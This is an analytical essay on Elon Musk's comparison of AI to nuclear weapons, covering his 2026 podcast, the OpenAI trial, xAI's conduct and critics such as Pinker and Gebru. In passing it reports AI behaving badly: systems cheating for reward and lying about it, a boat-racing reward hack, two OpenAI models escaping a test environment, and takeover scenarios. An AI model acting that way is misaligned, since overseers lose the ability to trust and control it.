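Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the available atoms. Musk answered this objection better, arguing that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would destroy everything the AI could learn from watching people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, responds that the AI could simply make its robots different from one another. He adds that the easiest way for an AI to answer the question of where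 humanity will go is to make the answer "nowhere". Bostrom's argument about the machine that calculates pi also applies, because understanding the universe is a goal with no natural end and so gives a machine reasons to gather resources. An AI that kept people to study them would have no obvious reason to keep eight billion of them, or to let them live as they liked.

Much of AI training rewards a system for solving problems, and Patel pointed out that a system can earn the reward by cheating and then lying about it. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk agreed that developers need good tools for looking inside an AI's mind, and praised Anthropic's work on them. He claimed only that trying to give an AI the right values is better than not trying.

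"I don't think humans will be in control" of something vastly more intelligent, Musk told Patel. In 2015 he had wanted to spread AI widely so that no single owner or machine could dominate. By 2026 he was relying on the machine's values to make it safe, but he still thought he should build it.

Safety may not have been Musk's only motive. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good, but wanted to be there to see it even if it was not. That wish would give him a reason to build AI even if the safety argument for building it first fails.

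### The Cursor meeting of August 2026

In August 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, which relied on five anonymous insiders, reports that Musk called in to a staff meeting that day and said that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing. Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'* relays the report's further claim that Musk said AI models are sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. These are a reporter's paraphrases, and Musk may have given reasons that the insiders left out.

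In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, a column for the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026) objects that being first gains nothing if AI will escape control no matter who builds it. He writes that one can argue the spread of nuclear weapons deters their use, but that Musk's reasoning is more like expecting annihilation anyway and wanting to build the biggest bomb first. He adds that Musk did not even argue that only his company could be trusted to build AI safely.

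The reported remarks are easier to defend alongside what Musk had told Patel six months earlier. The first builder of a superintelligence might shape its values before losing control of it, and those values could decide what happens to everyone. So inevitable loss of control does not by itself make it pointless to be first.

But this defence needs several further assumptions. The builder must know how to give an AI the values it intends, and the AI must keep those values as it becomes more capable. The first system must also stay ahead of later ones with worse values. If nobody can correct the system after launch, a mistake is permanent, which is a reason to get the values right rather than launch early. Musk's admission that his company was behind further weakens the case. In the invented example, a developer with a 10% chance of winning, rather than 50%, reduces the risk by only one percentage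 point, so making the race even slightly more dangerous would cancel the benefit.

The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway is also open to challenge. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the idea that humanity's only hope is for AI to find humans worth keeping, because people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. A ban would need the agreement of China, among others, and is not the most likely outcome. But Bates reported that, a few weeks after the Cursor meeting, Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Musk could consistently believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that developers can delay it, but if they can delay it, he has less reason to hurry.

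### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On his first day of testimony, he said of AI, "It could kill us all." He told the jury he wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator* and had "extreme concerns", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026).

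Neither that report nor Roytburg's mentions anyone quoting the nuclear comparison in court, and neither Bloomberg nor the Associated Press mentions it in their coverage of the following two days. Somebody may have quoted it at another point in the trial. The closest thing among the known exhibits is Altman's "Manhattan Project" email, in which he uses the bomb project as a model for organising research, not as a measure of danger.

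OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, attributed the suit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. He also questioned how much Musk had done to support the safer AI developer he said he wanted. In 2015 Musk told his co-founders to announce a $1 billion commitment because anything near $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Musk replied that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

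Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports an exchange that is more damaging to the build-first argument. Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". When Savitt asked whether xAI carried that risk, Musk said yes. He maintained that he objected only to turning a nonprofit into a business. But nonprofit status was a large part of why OpenAI was supposed to be safer than Google, and xAI never relied on it.

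The next morning the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, raised the same tension with Musk's lawyers. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she told them Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". A defender of the build-first argument would say that Musk is building the company because of those risks, but the judge ordered both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity for the rest of the trial. She said that a federal court might one day hold a trial on those dangers.

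In May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. Because the verdict rested on the filing deadline, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises.

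## How critics and supporters have quoted the line

The judge in Oakland remarked that Musk was building the technology he warned about, a criticism journalists had been making for three years. Other critics say the danger is imaginary, or that talking about it distracts from real harms and helps to sell AI. Supporters cite Musk's warnings as a sign that even the industry is afraid. Only some of these critics and supporters quote the nuclear comparison, and many are responding to his warnings in general.

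### A company older than the pause letter

*Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which Musk signed. He was the company's sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. He was also recruiting for a "non-woke" rival to ChatGPT, and Data Center Dynamics lists Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind, among the recruits.

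In April Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* relays the claim, which came from unnamed sources. PC Gamer's *Calling for a pause on AI experimentation then spending millions on GPUs* accused Musk of "taking up the very sceptre he attempted to block". Its complaint was about the letter calling for a pause, not the nuclear comparison.

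Buying chips did not break the letter's terms, because the company was only a few weeks old and had no system close to GPT-4, the letter's threshold. The purchase still looks bad because a six-month halt by the leading companies would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

Musk's defence, so far as he has offered one, is that he never expected anyone to agree to the pause, and that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, a careful developer should build it. The dates show that he did not wait for the call for a pause to fail before starting a company. He may have wanted the pause and registered the company in case he didn't get it. Registering a company is cheap and did not commit him to much.

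### Grok 4 and "game on"

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its newest model, without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities and dangers and how it tested for them. Nolan (2025) contrasted the release with Musk's nuclear comparison in the headline of *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, which ends "despite calling AI more 'dangerous than nukes'".

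Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He objected that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed to behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as the model looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

Marks works for a competitor, but xAI had itself promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, responded to the criticism by saying that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a model card with results of such tests in August 2025, about six weeks after it released the model.

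Musk's 2018 claim does not strictly cover Grok 4, since he limited it to superintelligence, a limit the headline omits. The contrast still has some force, because outsiders need safety reports to judge how far a company has got, and someone who expects a later system to be more dangerous than a nuclear warhead has more reason than most to publish them.

At about the same time, Musk wrote on X that he had "resisted AI for too long" and been "living in denial", adding, "Now it is game on." According to Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"*, he was responding to a post that quoted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang had praised xAI for installing 100,000 Nvidia chips in 19 days to build its Colossus supercomputer.

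Musk did not mention danger in the post, though a critic could read it as a retraction of ten years of warnings. The word "resisted" also fits poorly with his record, since he had helped found one AI laboratory in 2015 and launched another in 2023. He probably meant that he regretted competing so late, and readers can infer little from that about how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

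By June 2026 SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, was renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The business then grew:

- IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator put the agreements at up to $120.5 billion.
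- Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, cites The New York Times for payments of about $3.1 billion a month.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that those two customers now provide more than half of SpaceX's income.

In September 2026, Musk endorsed a call for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, who was a customer of his. Five days later, Grech wrote that the three words had "cost Elon Musk nothing". President Trump had by then dismissed the idea as a "sick conspiracy", and Grech accused Musk and Sam Altman of cowardice for not defending it. He contrasted them with Anthropic, which had lost federal business after refusing a Pentagon contract.

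"Nothing" was slightly too strong. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies' public agreement to slow down illegally restrained competition. But Musk may not have foreseen the suit, so it is poor evidence that he was willing to make a sacrifice.

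Musk's financial interest in a slowdown is also mixed. If Anthropic trained fewer large models, it might rent fewer computers from SpaceX. But a slowdown would give SpaceX's own models, which he had admitted were behind, time to catch up.

In November Musk made a similar charge against Anthropic, which was paying him for computing power at the time. He mocked the company by warning that it might itself create the superintelligence it feared, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

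### From insincere to false

Even if the critics are right that Musk does not believe his own warning, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. A critic who concludes that AI is not very dangerous because Musk builds it must also assume that he would not build it if he thought it dangerous, and that his private opinion about the danger is reliable.

The first premise is doubtful, because someone who fears AI may still build it out of ambition or because they accept the build-first argument. The second premise is awkward for critics who call Musk a hypocrite, because they would need it but don't usually rate his judgement of AI highly.

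Musk's conduct matters to anyone who believed the nuclear comparison because he made it. If he was insincere, they lose that reason to believe it, but his insincerity would not be a reason to think the comparison is false. They would have to assess the arguments directly, and Nick Bostrom's case for the danger of superintelligence is no weaker because Musk recommended his book.

### Zuckerberg and Pinker on whether the danger is real

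Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), had been arguing with Musk since 2014. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's home that November, where Facebook executives and researchers tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. The researcher Yann LeCun remembered Musk telling them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous."

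Metz quotes the 2014 post to explain what Zuckerberg found alarmist, but Zuckerberg's public attack in July 2017 was a response to later remarks. Musk had just called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", Fortune (2017) reported, and a viewer of a live broadcast asked Zuckerberg about it. According to Axios (2017), Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" and said AI would greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

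Neither man gave much of an argument. AI could bring large benefits and still be very dangerous, and Musk expected both. Zuckerberg has since moved somewhat closer to Musk's view. A 2026 lawsuit against Meta and other companies quotes Zuckerberg as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including how to keep it under human control.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker did answer the nuclear comparison itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he quotes it without "potentially". He calls climate change and nuclear war serious but solvable, and puts an AI takeover among the "more dubious" scenarios, which reverses Musk's ranking. He gives three main reasons:

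- Being intelligent is different from wanting power. Humans want to dominate because natural selection is competitive, and a designed machine need not have that urge.
- Intelligence is a set of skills for particular problems, not a single force that can grow without limit. Even a brilliant machine would need factories, materials and energy to build itself better chips.
- Stories about an AI that wrecks the world by taking an order literally contradict themselves. People clever enough to build such a machine would have to be foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and the machine would have to be brilliant but unable to understand what they meant.

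Bostrom already answered the first point by arguing that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources. The second is a good argument against an overnight takeover, but a slower machine could still acquire factories or persuade people to run them.

Events have weakened Pinker's third point the most. Developers do test their models, but in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment. A system can also pursue the goal its makers wrote down instead of the one they intended. Metz describes an OpenAI program that kept scoring points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, though Metz reported the same year that OpenAI had set out to build superintelligence.

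Pinker went further on a podcast in February 2018. He compared fears about AI to fears about the Y2K bug and accused Musk of hypocrisy, according to NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*. Pinker said that if Musk were serious, he would stop building self-driving cars. That remark provoked Musk's reply about narrow AI. Morris sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly".

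Pinker gave a better answer when an interviewer raised the distinction between narrow and general AI: he said that general AI does not exist and is "probably an incoherent concept". C C's *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, a forum post, reproduces the exchange. If he is right, it is unclear what Musk was comparing to nukes. But the comparison requires only a system that is better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and such a system could have many separate skills.

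### Distraction and advertising

Some critics are less concerned with whether the danger is real than with the effect of talking about it. Jerome Pesenti, then Facebook's head of AI, raised both issues in May 2020. He wrote that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about", arguing that there was no such thing as artificial general intelligence and that nobody was close to matching human intelligence. In a further post, which The Next Web reproduces, he wrote that Musk talked about the wrong risks and was "distracting us from the real issues (eg fairness)".

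Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, was responding to a CNBC report on Musk's reputation among AI researchers. In Business Insider's *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* (2020), the reporter, not Pesenti, brings up nuclear weapons. Musk replied only "Facebook sucks", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made the distraction argument more carefully on 31 March 2023, in a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their earlier paper on the dangers of language models. They objected that the letter overlooked harms companies were already causing: exploiting workers, taking data to build products, spreading large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what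 their systems produce. They were answering the letter and the outlook behind it, and did not discuss whether AI is worse than nuclear weapons.

The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) applies the same argument to Musk's testimony in the OpenAI trial. It says that talk of extermination obscures the deaths that AI is already helping to cause in war. The article lists xAI among the companies that sell language models to the Pentagon, and quotes a warning that existing models push militaries towards nuclear escalation. If that warning is right, ranking AI against nuclear weapons is less useful, because the two dangers would partly overlap.

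Critics who say the danger is unreal need different evidence from those who say talking about it is a distraction. The first group has to show that superintelligence is impossible, far off or easy to control. The second could be right even if Musk is right about superintelligence, but they have to show that attention to future dangers takes attention away from present ones. The pause letter raised propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control. Hendrycks has argued that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true in principle, though politicians have limited time and companies may prefer rules about machines that do not exist yet.

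Another suspicion is that alarm about AI helps sell products. At a conference in January 2017, somebody asked Musk how society could live alongside superintelligence. He answered that people needed a direct connection between their brains and machines. A few months later, Metz writes, Musk unveiled Neuralink, which aimed to build one. He may have founded the company because he was worried about AI, but it also gave him a product to offer people who shared that concern.

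### Supporters, from Cambridge to a San Francisco court

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was the first research institute to cite the line, doing so within days in a short notice dated 5 August 2014, *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence*. CSER kept the word "potentially" and identified Bostrom as a member of its board. It used the notice as publicity, mentioning that news outlets had named the centre as one of the few places studying such dangers, and did not argue that AI is worse than nuclear weapons.

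In 2018, a sceptic could still say that the experts disagreed with Musk. That March, the same month as the 2018 version of Musk's line, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a conference that Musk's allies were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe argument". Piper (2018) replied to this sort of dismissal in November in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, arguing that the risk was not just a "weird worry" of Musk's.

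The Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, made Etzioni's description untenable. More than 100 AI professors signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also signed it. Hassabis had told Metz in 2018 that Musk's views were extreme. Musk was not among the prominent signatories.

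The statement only puts AI "alongside" nuclear war, so it is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously, but no evidence that they accept Musk's ranking.

The most consequential use of Musk's warnings so far may be in a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking a court in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and other cyberattacks by AI systems, then turns to the companies' own warnings. It quotes Musk's phrases "summoning the demon", from 2014, and "civilization destruction", from the 2023 Carlson interview, neither of which mentions nuclear weapons. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants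 to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) repeats the second phrase.

The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to disaster. This fits Amodei, whom they quote as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, but the two Musk quotations contain no odds.

Quoting the warnings helps the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. A warning can show what an executive believed without showing that the belief was true, but the complaint also cites the cyberattacks and says that science and independent experts support the companies' claims.

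### Warnings from people who profit

Supporters often argue that a warning from someone who makes money from AI deserves extra weight. Courts reason similarly about statements against interest, because people seldom say things that hurt them unless they believe them. Executives who call their own company's product deadly invite regulation and frighten customers.

Critics reply that warnings about AI's dangers can also promote it. An investor who hears that AI "could end civilisation" may conclude that it is the most powerful technology ever made. Rules written in response to such warnings may also burden small competitors more than large companies.

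How much the reply weakens the argument depends on how often executives who see no danger would warn of it anyway. Suppose half of all AI executives privately believe in the danger, and half of those believers say so in public. If speaking out hurts business, perhaps only 5% of the nonbelievers would do it, and about 91% of the warnings would be sincere (0.50 ÷ 0.55). If warnings attract money, perhaps 40% of the nonbelievers would give them, and the sincere share would fall to about 56% (0.50 ÷ 0.90). These percentages are made up, but they illustrate how much weaker a warning becomes as evidence of belief when it attracts money.

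By this test, Musk's earlier warnings are better evidence of what he believed than his later ones. In August 2014 he had no AI laboratory of his own to advertise, although he had invested in two. The post required little sacrifice, but in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, according to Metz. By March 2023 he had registered a company that would gain if its competitors stopped. By 2026 he was selling computing power to one of those competitors and trying to overtake it.

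Some people have given up much more to issue a warning. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026 after working for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). His warning is hard to dismiss as advertising because he no longer had a product to sell. His resignation is evidence of his sincerity, but he could still be mistaken about the danger.
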